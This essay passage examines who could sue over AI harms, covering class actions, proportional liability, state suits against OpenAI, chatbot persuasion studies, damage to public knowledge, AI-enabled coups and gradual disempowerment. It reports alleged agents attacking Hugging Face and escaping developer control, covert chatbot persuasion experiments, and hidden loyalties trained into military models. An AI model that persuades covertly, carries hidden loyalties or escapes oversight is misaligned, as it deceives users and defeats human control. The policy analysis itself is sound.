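Victims of a chatbot have one advantage over victims of a chemical, because conversations leave records that may show the chatbot encouraged a particular person to harm themselves, as Adam Raine's estate alleges. It is harder to prove that a chatbot caused a particular person's harm when no single conversation would reveal it, as with a gradual loss of the ability to concentrate.

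### Harm that appears in 30 years

If a company discounts future costs at 7% a year, paying $1 billion in 30 years matters as much to it as paying $131 million today. If it also has only a 50% chance of surviving that long, the figure falls to about $66 million. The company would then refuse to spend $100 million on a precaution certain to prevent the harm.

Discounting is reasonable in itself, because a company that invested $131 million today at 7% would have $1 billion for its victims in 30 years. But nothing makes the company set that money aside, and if it has closed by then, it will pay them nothing. Companies may also discount the future more steeply than the public would want. At 2% a year, the same $1 billion would count as $552 million today.

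Time limits can end a claim even if the company survives. Some start when the victim discovers the injury, like the six-year limit in the Future of Life Institute's bill. Others start at an earlier event, such as the sale of the product, and can expire before the injury appears. The European Union's 2024 product liability directive, which covers software, has both kinds. Claimants have three years after learning of the damage and who is responsible for it, but normally no more than ten years after the product went on the market. The ten-year limit rises to 25 years for personal injuries that are slow to appear.

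Such limits make sense because memories fade and companies lose documents. But suppose an AI companion affects how eight-year-olds form relationships, and the damage becomes clear only when they are 35. Even the 25-year limit would have passed, and the developer might have deleted the model and its records long before.

### Accidents at the end of a long chain

A developer that publishes details of its model may speed up a race between developers that ends in another company's accident. Weil, who uses Meta as an example of such a developer, thinks making it pay for the accident would be neither appropriate nor feasible.

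The economic theory of causation only partly explains why these harms escape the courts. Ben-Shahar discusses an 1899 case in which a tree fell on a speeding streetcar. The streetcar would have escaped had it been going slower, but speeding did not make it more likely to be hit, since the tree could have fallen anywhere along the route. The court therefore did not treat the speeding as the legal cause. The developer's disclosure, by contrast, does make an accident more likely.

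One obstacle is proving what caused the harm. A court that was 70% sure of each of three independent links in the causal chain would be only 34% sure of the whole chain. The company that had the accident was in a better position to prevent it, and having to pay for it in full would give the company a reason not to rush. Liability for disclosures might stop developers from publishing information that makes everyone's models safer.

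Liability gives developers little reason to share what they learn about safety. A developer that publishes a new safety technique may prevent accidents at other companies, but publishing it doesn't reduce the developer's own liability. Weil suggests prizes and other public subsidies for safety research.

### Class actions

In a class action, one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The shopping assistant's users could bring a single claim for $1 billion, and $10 million of expert testing would cost them five cents each. Few people would fill in a form to collect $5, but this doesn't weaken deterrence as long as the company pays the full $1 billion and doesn't get the unclaimed money back.

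American courts allow a class action only if the claims have enough in common. AI can make this harder to show, or easier if one system replaces many human decision-makers. In Wal-Mart v. Dukes (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together over pay and promotion, partly because thousands of managers had made the decisions separately. If a single algorithm had made them, the women's experts could have tested it for bias. Tenants have used a similar argument against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to many landlords, but the defendants reply that each landlord decided whether to follow the recommendations.

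Every customer who reads a web page sees the same promise, but a chatbot may tell each customer something different, and may answer the same question differently on another day. If a case depends on what the chatbot said, the court may have to consider the conversations one by one.

Recent cases against OpenAI fit this pattern. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action on 13 October 2026 over the company's acquisition of children's data. The next day, people who say OpenAI's products harmed them filed four separate suits. A company can collect data from millions of children in the same way, but the harm a chatbot does depends on the conversation and the user.

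Legislatures can make class actions easier by basing liability on how a developer trained its model, since the training was the same for every user. They can also set a fixed payment for a prohibited act, so plaintiffs don't have to prove what harm followed. An Illinois law on biometric data sets damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation, and Facebook settled a class action under it for $650 million.

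A fixed payment may bear no relation to the harm. At $1,000 per user, the owner of the shopping assistant would owe $200 billion for causing $1 billion of harm. Federal courts may also turn away people who have suffered no concrete injury, even if a statute entitles them to payment.

Companies can block many class actions through their terms of use, because US courts generally enforce clauses that require customers to bring claims individually before a private arbitrator. These clauses don't normally bind people who never used the product.

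### Paying in proportion to the probability

Combining 13,000 claims doesn't help them pass the 50% test if each has only a 23% chance of being right. Under proportional liability, the company would pay each victim about $23,000, or about $300 million in total, which equals the harm it caused. Ben-Shahar credits Shavell with showing that this rule gives companies the right incentive to take care, while the 50% test does not.

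The main argument for the 50% test is that it produces smaller errors in individual cases. Ben-Shahar, following an analysis by David Kaye, gives the example of a $100 loss where there is a 40% chance that the defendant caused it. If the court awards nothing, there is a 40% chance that the defendant should have paid $100, so the expected error is $40. If the court awards $40, the defendant pays $60 too little if it caused the loss and $40 too much if it didn't, so the expected error is $48.

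That is a reason to keep the test if the purpose of a trial is to reach the most accurate verdict. For deterrence, it matters more that a company that causes 40% of the losses never pays for any of them. But proportional liability compensates every real victim for only part of their loss, and it pays 10,000 people whose breakdowns the chatbot didn't cause. It would also be expensive to run, because people with weak cases could sue, each case might have more defendants, and courts would need the exact probability that the chatbot caused the harm instead of just deciding whether it was above 50%.

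Proportional liability also affects who looks for evidence. Under the 50% test, claimants have a strong reason to find out what caused their injuries, because otherwise they get nothing. If they could collect 23% of their damages without doing so, they might not bother. But proportional liability gives a company more reason to produce evidence that clears it, which could help in AI cases because the developer usually has the best records.

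Courts have used a version of this rule when victims could not tell which company had harmed them. In Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980), the California Supreme Court considered DES, a drug that doctors had prescribed to pregnant women. Some of the women's daughters developed cancer years later and could not identify the maker of the pills. The court made each manufacturer liable according to its share of the market.

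Dividing liability by market share would work less well for AI. The DES manufacturers sold the same drug, but two chatbots with equal market shares may do very different amounts of harm. Ben-Shahar also reports the objection that, even when products are alike, a company with a 20% share that prevents $100 of harm reduces its own liability by only $20, and its competitors get the rest of the benefit. For common injuries, courts could reduce both problems by comparing injury rates among users of different models.

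Some injuries have several causes that make each other worse. In one of Ben-Shahar's examples, smoking carries a 4% risk of an illness and using a certain product carries a 1% risk, but doing both carries a 15% risk. Neither cause alone accounts for the extra ten percentage points, and critics of one proposed formula argue that there is no single logically correct way to divide them. Courts would face the same difficulty if a chatbot were most dangerous to people who were already ill.

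A more radical proposal is to make companies pay for creating a risk, whether or not the harm occurs. Someone with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $100,000 injury would collect $100 now. This would remove the problem of delay, since the company would pay while it was still in business. But most recipients would never be injured, and the few who were would receive only $100. Few people would sue for $100 on their own, so the scheme would depend on class actions.

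### Suits by governments

A government can sue on behalf of the public without gathering the victims. American tobacco litigation shows how much such suits can recover and how long they can take. A smoker first sued a cigarette company in 1954. For the next forty years smokers recovered almost nothing, because the companies could dispute what had caused each illness and argue that smokers had accepted the risk.

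In 1994 Mississippi tried another approach, suing for the money it had spent treating sick smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The state had not chosen to smoke, and it could use statistics to estimate its losses across thousands of patients. Other states followed. In November 1998, 46 states settled for about $206 billion over 25 years. The other four had already settled for about $40 billion.

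The $246 billion in tobacco settlements is small compared with the harm. The US Surgeon General estimated in 2014 that smoking had killed more than 20 million Americans since 1964, so the settlements come to about $12,000 per death. They covered the states' costs rather than the value of the lives, which is officially $14.2 million each in the US. The 44-year wait also weakened deterrence, because at a 7% discount rate a company in 1954 would have valued a dollar due in 1998 at about five cents. The companies raised cigarette prices soon after the settlement, so smokers paid much of the cost, although higher prices also discourage smoking.

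States have recovered money from social media companies much faster. In 2023, 42 state attorneys general sued Meta, alleging that it had designed its platforms to be addictive to children. Meta settled in August 2026 for up to $18 billion, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a report from the newsletter Platformer. In a separate case, a New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties on Meta for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children. A judge later ordered another $567 million in relief.

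Eight state attorneys general used the same approach in separate suits they filed against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. The suits rely mainly on consumer protection laws, which prohibit companies from selling a dangerous product and lying about it. A state can therefore win by proving that OpenAI made false claims about safety, without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

This lets the states raise harms that individuals would find difficult to take to court. Bernard and Hendrix list suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice, delusions, poor tax advice, harm to critical thinking, the collection of children's data, and AI agents that commit computer crimes. Florida's earlier suit, filed in June, also alleges cognitive decline, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. Idaho mentions "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse",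 as quoted in the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

A complaint can list a harm without making the company pay for it. Florida seeks up to $10,000 per violation, as well as damages and other relief. The maximum penalty would be $10 billion if a court counted each of a million misled users as a violation, but $1 million if it counted 100 misleading advertisements. Neither figure depends on how much harm ChatGPT did. A company that openly warned of the same dangers might also have a good defence to a claim of deception.

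OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for young users and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. Platformer expects OpenAI to argue that the US Constitution protects ChatGPT's output as speech, and that the people who came to harm were in crisis before they used it.

California's suit, filed on 16 November, relies less on past injuries. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days in July, and that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The attorney general argues that the resulting danger to the public makes OpenAI a public nuisance, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face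 hack*. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

If that argument succeeds, a state could act on some near misses without waiting for an injured person to sue. This would fill one of the gaps in Weil's scheme, but it would not make OpenAI pay the expected cost of a catastrophe. California is seeking civil penalties, changes to how the company operates, and any profits from the practices it considers dangerous, but a company may profit little from a reckless test that could have done enormous damage.

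The eight states are also asking courts to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models share human values. A judge would then have to decide what counts as sufficient proof, and nobody yet knows how to provide it. The order would bind only OpenAI, just as Meta's settlement did not require other companies to adopt the same safety measures. Competitors could keep building self-improving models until a state sued them too.

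## Who could sue over damage to public knowledge?

Epistemic degradation is a decline in a society's ability to find out what is true and reason about it together. For example, people might believe more falsehoods or stop trusting accurate reports. AI could contribute to this, but someone who wanted to sue over it would struggle to say what they personally had lost.

### Can chatbots change political opinions?

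Language models can change people's political opinions by talking with them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers collected nearly 77,000 responses. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by about 9 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

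The most persuasive models gave people the most information. Telling a model to present facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use stories or appeal to people's values, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. In the most persuasive setups, the models made about 22 checkable statements per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average setup. But the falsehoods don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, since telling one model to make things up produced more false statements without changing more minds. This is a problem for anyone hoping to sue, because a campaign could shift opinions with statements that are mostly true.

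Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested persuasion about candidates instead of issues, with 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of political advertising, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). Similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles produced shifts of about 10 points, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

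Voting plans changed less in the United States. After talking to the pro-Harris chatbot, participants were 2.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris. The pro-Trump chatbot added 1.4 points for Trump.

Chatbots can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. A conversation with a chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed the most opinions did not produce the most signatures.

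*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with champion debaters who had researched the issues and could win cash bonuses. AI changed opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' typing speed and message length, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it, so its advantage may come mostly from how much it can write.

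### Small effects in ordinary use

All these experiments paid people to have a conversation they might never have had otherwise. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) instead gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot to use for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, the researchers secretly told some of the chatbots to argue against their user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.

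Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group had a single open conversation about basic income at the end, which moved their opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the question had been a ballot proposal, the hidden persuasion would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the open conversation would have shifted it by 21.

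One reason is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject. Passing mentions also had little effect on the people who saw them. Users rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did and were less willing to keep using it.

A determined company could probably shift opinions more, because the researchers kept the chatbot restrained and changed only its instructions, not its training. But they chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views, and opinions about a presidential candidate should be harder to move.

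Other evidence points to modest effects. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found in a survey experiment with 5,267 people that a chatbot was no more persuasive than a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. It also reports that chatbots' answers about how, when and where to vote were usually 92% to 95% accurate, though less so in Spanish.

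Suppose all the chatbots that those 8% consulted had favored the same candidate and had changed votes by the 2.1 points that Lin and colleagues found for Harris. The overall shift would be about 0.17 points, or 6,800 votes in a state with 4 million voters. That would decide only a very close race, which does sometimes happen.

*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that this sum was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure and that Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the ads. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) notes that Republicans then suffered heavy losses. A party can lose for many reasons, so the result is weak evidence of whether the ads worked.

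### Fake accounts and doubts about real evidence

AI lets a small group imitate a large number of independent people. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in real news outlets (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). Some outlets published them. This shows that the method can fool editors, but it doesn't show how many readers changed their minds.

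Chatbots can repeat what influence campaigns publish. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from a Russia-linked fake video of James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Talarico won the election.

Synthetic content can also do damage when nobody believes it. In Axios's *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), law professor Nathaniel Persily says the greater danger is people dismissing real evidence as a deepfake. Chatbots are little help in telling real from fake. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center found that most chatbots they tested couldn't identify AI-made images, audio or video, even when the chatbots had made the content themselves.

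### Lost income, uniform opinion and lost skill

AI can answer questions using journalists' work without sending readers to the journalists. The Pew Research Center (2025) studied the Google searches of 900 US adults and found that they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared and 15% when none did. The searches that produce summaries may differ from the others, so the summaries may not explain the whole gap.

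Some of the people who lose income can sue. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. But copyright law protects the authors' work, not the public's access to reliable information. If a local newspaper closes because it lost its readers to AI summaries, the town's residents have no claim of their own.

Widespread use of a few models could also make people's ideas more alike. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, asked about 300 people to write short stories. Readers rated the stories written with AI suggestions more highly, but those stories were more alike. Political opinions may not work the same way, but in a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot told to be positive about social media moved opinions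 by 0.168 standard deviations among people paid to discuss the subject. A popular model with a similar slant would push all its users in the same direction, so their mistakes would not cancel out.

People may also lose skills they hand over to AI. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students and gave some of them a chatbot for maths practice. The chatbot raised their practice scores by 48%, but in a later exam without it they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints written with teachers' help largely avoided the problem. The study covers only one school subject, but it suggests that product design matters a great deal.

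### A voter goes to court

Suppose a political consultancy uses an AI model to run thousands of fake accounts during a US Senate race. The accounts falsely tell 400,000 voters that one candidate took bribes. That candidate loses by 10,000 votes. Maria, who supported the candidate, sues the consultancy in federal court for damages.

A plaintiff's first problem is standing. In TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The Supreme Court let only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses claim damages. It held that the other 6,332 could not, even though Congress had given them a right to sue, because they had suffered no concrete harm. To decide whether a harm is concrete, the Court asks whether it closely resembles one that courts have traditionally recognised,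 such as damage to property or reputation.

Maria's injury is that she lives in a state where lies may have decided an election, and her neighbours share that injury equally. Federal courts generally refuse to hear complaints that a person shares with the whole public. Her complaint would be more personal if the accounts had fooled her into changing her own vote, but it would still not closely resemble a traditional injury. State courts don't have to follow the federal rule, and some might hear her case.

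A state court would then ask whether the consultancy owed her a duty of care. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons, two people needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms they had picked using a guidebook. A federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026), an article for the free-speech group FIRE, lists similar rulings about textbooks, songs and games. Courts have made exceptions, for instance when a magazine carried a "gun for hire" advertisement that led to a murder. But a disappointed voter is unlikely to win damages when people who needed liver transplants could not.

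The consultancy would also have a free-speech defence. Since New York Times v. Sullivan (1964), American courts have treated awarding damages for speech as government action, which the First Amendment limits. In United States v. Alvarez (2012), the Supreme Court declined to exclude false statements in general from First Amendment protection, and political speech gets the strongest protection. States have more room to punish lies about when or how to vote. A foreign government running the same accounts from abroad would have a weaker free-speech defence, but Maria would have little hope of collecting damages from it. She would also struggle to sue the social media platform, because US law generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

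Finally, Maria would have to prove causation. The candidate needed just over 5,000 people to switch their votes. If the accounts were as persuasive as the hidden chatbot in the basic-income experiment, they switched about 4,000. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 14,800 votes in the intended direction to 6,400 in the other, and the estimate comes from a different kind of campaign on a different subject. No court could use it to find that the accounts probably decided the election. Even if better evidence showed that they had, the court would still have to decide how much money to award for one supporter's disappointment.

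A state attorney general wouldn't need a personal injury, but would run into the same free-speech defence.

### Defamation and fraud

The candidate has a much better claim than Maria, and a donor who gave money to a fake charity the accounts advertised would have one too.

| | Maria | The candidate, for defamation | The donor, for fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Shared with the public | A damaged reputation | Money |
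| Duty | None to the public at large | Not to spread damaging lies about a person | Not to lie to get someone's money |
| Free-speech defence | Strong | Fails if the consultancy knew the story was false or was reckless about it | Weak |
| Causation | Depends on thousands of other people's votes | Depends on who saw the lie and believed it | Payment records can show it |

*Addressing Misinformation and Disinformation* (Meese and Tan, 2026) describes how Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta for defamation after its chatbot falsely said he had taken part in the January 2021 Capitol riot. Meta settled, but a settlement sets no precedent. A public figure who went to trial would have to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. That is hard to show when a model produced the statement and no one at the company read it. It would be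 easier to sue a company that ignored a complaint and let its chatbot repeat the false statement.

Narrow rules can also be enforced without proof that anybody changed their vote. Meese and Tan describe a $6 million federal fine for a political consultant whose robocalls imitated President Biden's voice and urged people not to vote in New Hampshire's 2024 primary. The case concerned phone calls, which the government already regulated.

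Defamation and fraud law cover only part of the problem. If the accounts had spread true but one-sided stories, neither the candidate nor the donor would have a case. When voters dismiss a genuine recording as AI-made, there may be no one to sue.

### Labels and records of origin

Because most of this harm has no claimant, prevention has to come mainly from rules that apply beforehand. The most common rule requires a label on AI-generated content. At least 29 US states prohibit or restrict AI in campaign advertising, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026), but there is no federal rule. Franz and Ridout (2026) found that many of the ads they tracked did not disclose their use of AI, in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*. The Express Tribune (2026) describes an ad that disclosed it in small type in a corner of the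 screen.

A label may not do much even when people read it. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments were persuaded by an AI even though they knew it would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The philosopher Cailin O'Connor tells Axios that a fake scene can leave viewers with bad feelings about a politician even if they know it is fake. Information about a speaker's bias may help more. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found that large language models are less persuasive when people perceive them as politically biased. A label saying who paid for a chatbot and what it is trying to achieve might therefore do more good than the words "AI-generated".

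Provenance systems attach a signed record to a photo or video, showing where it came from and how it was edited. They address Persily's worry better than labels do, because a journalist can use the record to show that a recording is real. They are less useful for catching fakes, since many genuine files have no record and a forger can leave the record out.

Compulsory labels raise a free-speech objection because the government is forcing people to say something. A 2024 California law required labels on AI parodies of candidates, and a federal judge blocked most of it, noting that the label would have filled the whole screen of one satirist's video. Small labels on paid advertising are easier to defend. Requiring content to carry a record of its origin could also expose anonymous critics of a government, so a system that lets people leave out their names would be safer.

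### Risk assessments and tests for manipulation

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to look for ways their systems could foreseeably harm civic discourse and to reduce the risks they find. The duty applies even if nobody could prove an injury. Its main weakness is that each company assesses itself, and companies and regulators have no agreed way to measure civic discourse.

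Critics say a platform worried about penalties will remove lawful posts. Meese and Tan cite the legal scholar Martin Husovec's reply that the law targets the design of the whole system and does not authorise officials to ban particular lawful opinions. That distinction would matter less in the United States. In X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making platforms report how they handle categories such as misinformation.

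Developers could also test models for manipulation before release. In the experiments, changes in opinion didn't predict changes in behavior, so a test should measure both. It should also estimate how often persuasive content would reach users, as Velez and colleagues recommend, because a test based only on paid conversations would greatly overstate the danger.

Testing before release can't catch changes made afterwards. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small model that anyone can download and had a second model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. The small model's effect on opinions rose from about 6 points to 9, which matched a version of GPT-4o. A company could also change its chatbot's instructions after passing the test. But hidden persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes, so outside auditors could ask the same questions every week and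 look for a new slant.

A duty to test models and report the results is easier to reconcile with free speech than a limit on how persuasive models may be. If models persuade mainly by supplying information, such a limit would restrict how informative they can be, and an American court would probably strike it down.

### Data for researchers and money for journalism

Nobody outside the companies can say with confidence how often people discuss politics with chatbots. Anthropic reported that elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026, and politics and social issues more broadly in about 5.75%. Bode and Groome describe work by the political scientist Jonathan Nagler, who found political questions in 5% to 18% of queries in data from Grok and from ChatGPT users who had donated their conversations. These figures cover different products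 and people, and they use different definitions. Velez and colleagues had to build their own chatbot platform to run their experiment.

A law could require developers to give approved researchers data on what their chatbots tell people about politics. The other safeguards depend on knowing where the harm is, though the data would not prevent harm by itself. People may stop asking about sensitive subjects if they think outsiders could read their conversations, especially if the government chooses the outsiders. Sharing only totals and samples without names would address much of that concern, and auditors who put their own questions to the chatbots don't need users' conversations.

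Support for journalism is the only one of these measures that replaces lost income. Canada, for example, gives news organisations a tax credit for part of their journalists' wages. The free-speech worry here is that a government that pays newspapers can threaten to stop. In Arkansas Writers' Project v. Ragland (1987), the US Supreme Court struck down a sales tax that exempted some magazines because of their subject matter. A subsidy set by a fixed formula, such as an amount per reporter employed, leaves officials less room to reward friendly coverage, though someone still has to decide who counts as a reporter.

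## Who could sue when AI concentrates power?

AI could shift power away from voters, workers and officials, either to a few people or to institutions that nobody effectively controls. Few of the people who lost influence could sue over the loss, because the law does not generally treat a say in how society works as something a person owns. In Raines v. Byrd (1997), members of Congress challenged a law that let the president cancel individual spending items, arguing that it weakened their votes. The Supreme Court held that this injury was too abstract to give them standing to sue. A citizen who felt that AI had made their vote matter less would probably lack standing too.

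*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) separates decisive risks, in which an abrupt event causes extinction or permanent decline, from accumulative risks, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock makes it collapse. Power can shift in either way. A coup, which is decisive, has obvious culprits but may leave no independent court to try them. If people lose power gradually, there may be nobody specific to sue, even if the courts stay open. A few companies could also come to dominate the economy, quickly or slowly, and mostly by lawful means.

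### Coups that need fewer people

A coup normally depends on many people following orders. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea in December 2024, he sent soldiers and police to parliament, but many of them obeyed half-heartedly. Legislators got inside and voted against the decree within hours.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove a protection against coups by doing the work of the soldiers and officials who might refuse to take part. A head of state could deploy military AI that obeys only them. Someone at an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into models that the army later adopts. A small group could keep the most capable models to itself and use them to plan a coup and break into military computers.

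In July 2025, a Seoul court ordered Yoon to pay 104 citizens 100,000 won each, about $73, for the distress his decree had caused, and he appealed. The citizens could sue only because the attempt had failed. Giving the same award to all of the roughly 52 million South Koreans would cost about $3.8 billion, far more than one man could pay.

If a coup succeeds, the courts may approve it. Pakistan's Supreme Court upheld a 1958 coup, reasoning that a successful revolution creates its own legal order. The court rejected that reasoning in 1972, in a case about a later military ruler who had already lost power. AI might keep such a ruler in power for much longer. In *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Hadshar (2025) argues that strikes and uprisings would lose their force if AI did all the economic and military work. AI could also continue enforcing a dictator's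 values after the dictator's death.

Heavier penalties would not help much. People planning a coup already risk life in prison, and they go ahead because they expect to win. If they think they have a 90% chance of success, any penalty for failure carries only a tenth of the weight it would have if it were certain. AI that made coups more likely to succeed would weaken the deterrent further.

### Suing a government

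Governments can also gain power without a coup, for instance by using AI to watch far more people than police officers could. The US government has given up its immunity for many ordinary accidents, but not for officials' policy choices, and it has not accepted punitive damages or strict liability. The main changes Weil proposes for private companies therefore would not apply to the government. An official who violates someone's constitutional rights usually pays damages only if earlier law had clearly established the right, which is hard to show for a new use of AI. Companies that build equipment to the military's detailed specifications can share some of the government's protection.

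Secret surveillance is also hard to challenge in court. In Clapper v. Amnesty International (2013), lawyers, journalists and others challenged a surveillance law because they feared that the government was intercepting their calls. The Supreme Court held that they lacked standing because they could not show that interception was certainly about to happen.

Suing the government's suppliers is easier. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that by 2023 US police had run nearly a million facial recognition searches with software from Clearview AI, which had collected billions of images from sites such as Facebook. Clearview settled a lawsuit under the privacy laws of Illinois and other states for $50 million. The lawsuit was about how Clearview got the images, not how much power the police should have to search them.

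Court orders can sometimes stop a government. In 1952, steel companies sued after President Truman seized their mills during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled that Truman lacked the authority, and he gave the mills back. But the companies had lost control of their own property, which gave them a clear claim, and Truman obeyed the court.

Weil adds that liability would become less effective if governments took over the leading AI companies as the technology grew more powerful. Even if the companies stayed private, liability would do little to restrain officials who used their products.

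### A few very rich companies

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a milder outcome in which American voters keep electing whichever candidate offers them the most material benefits. They are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a handful of oligarchs decide the country's foreign policy and investments and shape what people read. Nobody has stolen an election, and it is hard to name anything a voter could sue over.

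The economy is still far from this point. Hadshar notes that no company's revenue reaches 1% of world output. OpenAI's revenue, $40 billion a year at its third-quarter pace, would have to grow about 29-fold to get there. Revenue is an imperfect measure of power, though, since a company with modest sales could control the most capable model.

Competition law is a partial exception to the lack of legal claims. In the United States, companies may not fix prices together or keep a monopoly by shutting out competitors, and customers who overpay as a result can sue for three times their loss.

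Suppose an AI company signs exclusive contracts that stop its competitors from renting enough chips. Its customers pay $12 billion for services that would have cost $10 billion in a competitive market. They lose $2 billion, so if they sue and win treble damages, the company owes them $6 billion. If one such claim in three succeeds, the company expects to pay $2 billion, the same as the overcharge.

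That sum leaves out people who bought nothing because the price was too high, since they paid no overcharge. It also leaves out the political influence the company gained. Competition law generally does not penalise lobbying, even for a law that would hurt competitors, so the company could spend the extra $2 billion persuading legislators to protect its position. Even if it had to pay damages years later, any law they passed might still be in force.

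A company that takes over the market with a better and cheaper model normally owes nothing, unless it sells below cost to drive out competitors and raise prices later. If it charges $8 billion for what its competitors would sell for $10 billion, its customers are $2 billion better off. This rule makes sense if the aim is to protect customers, but the cheaper company may gain more political power than one that overcharges. Employees whose jobs it automates usually have no claim either.

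### Institutions that stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control without anyone planning it. Economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Wages make up about 60% of US output, and consumer spending about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and skilled workers, which has given them reasons to provide schools and extend the right to vote.

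If AI did most of the work, these reasons would weaken. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue. Such states need little tax from their citizens and can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might likewise be able to ignore most voters. Companies and governments would still hand decisions to AI, because those that insisted on human oversight would be slower than their competitors.

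In the milder version, people stay comfortable but have little say in what happens. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until many cannot afford basic necessities.

A town's accounting firm might replace its staff with AI, while the council lets AI draft its regulations and the police buy software that predicts protests. Each decision may be lawful and even sensible. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a risk with many contributors and no single defining event. A resident who wanted to sue would therefore struggle to say who had caused the loss of control or when. Laws protecting the right to vote and to have each vote count equally might not help, because residents could keep both rights while elected councillors decided less and less.

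Compensation could even concentrate power further. Suppose the state taxed AI companies and paid displaced workers their old wages. The workers would have the same income, but they could no longer go on strike, and officials could threaten to stop the payments. Kulveit and colleagues warn that such redistribution would give the state economic leverage over its citizens just as it stopped needing their taxes.

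### Would people really lose control?

The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose power in this way but doubts that everyone would. If AI does the work, the income goes to the owners of the companies and data centres, who are people. If AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax them. Heads of government and of AI companies could also ask truthful AI advisers what was coming, and these leaders would be few enough to negotiate a way out. The author guesses that everyone losing power even though AI reliably does what people intend is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power among a few people or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't do what people intend.

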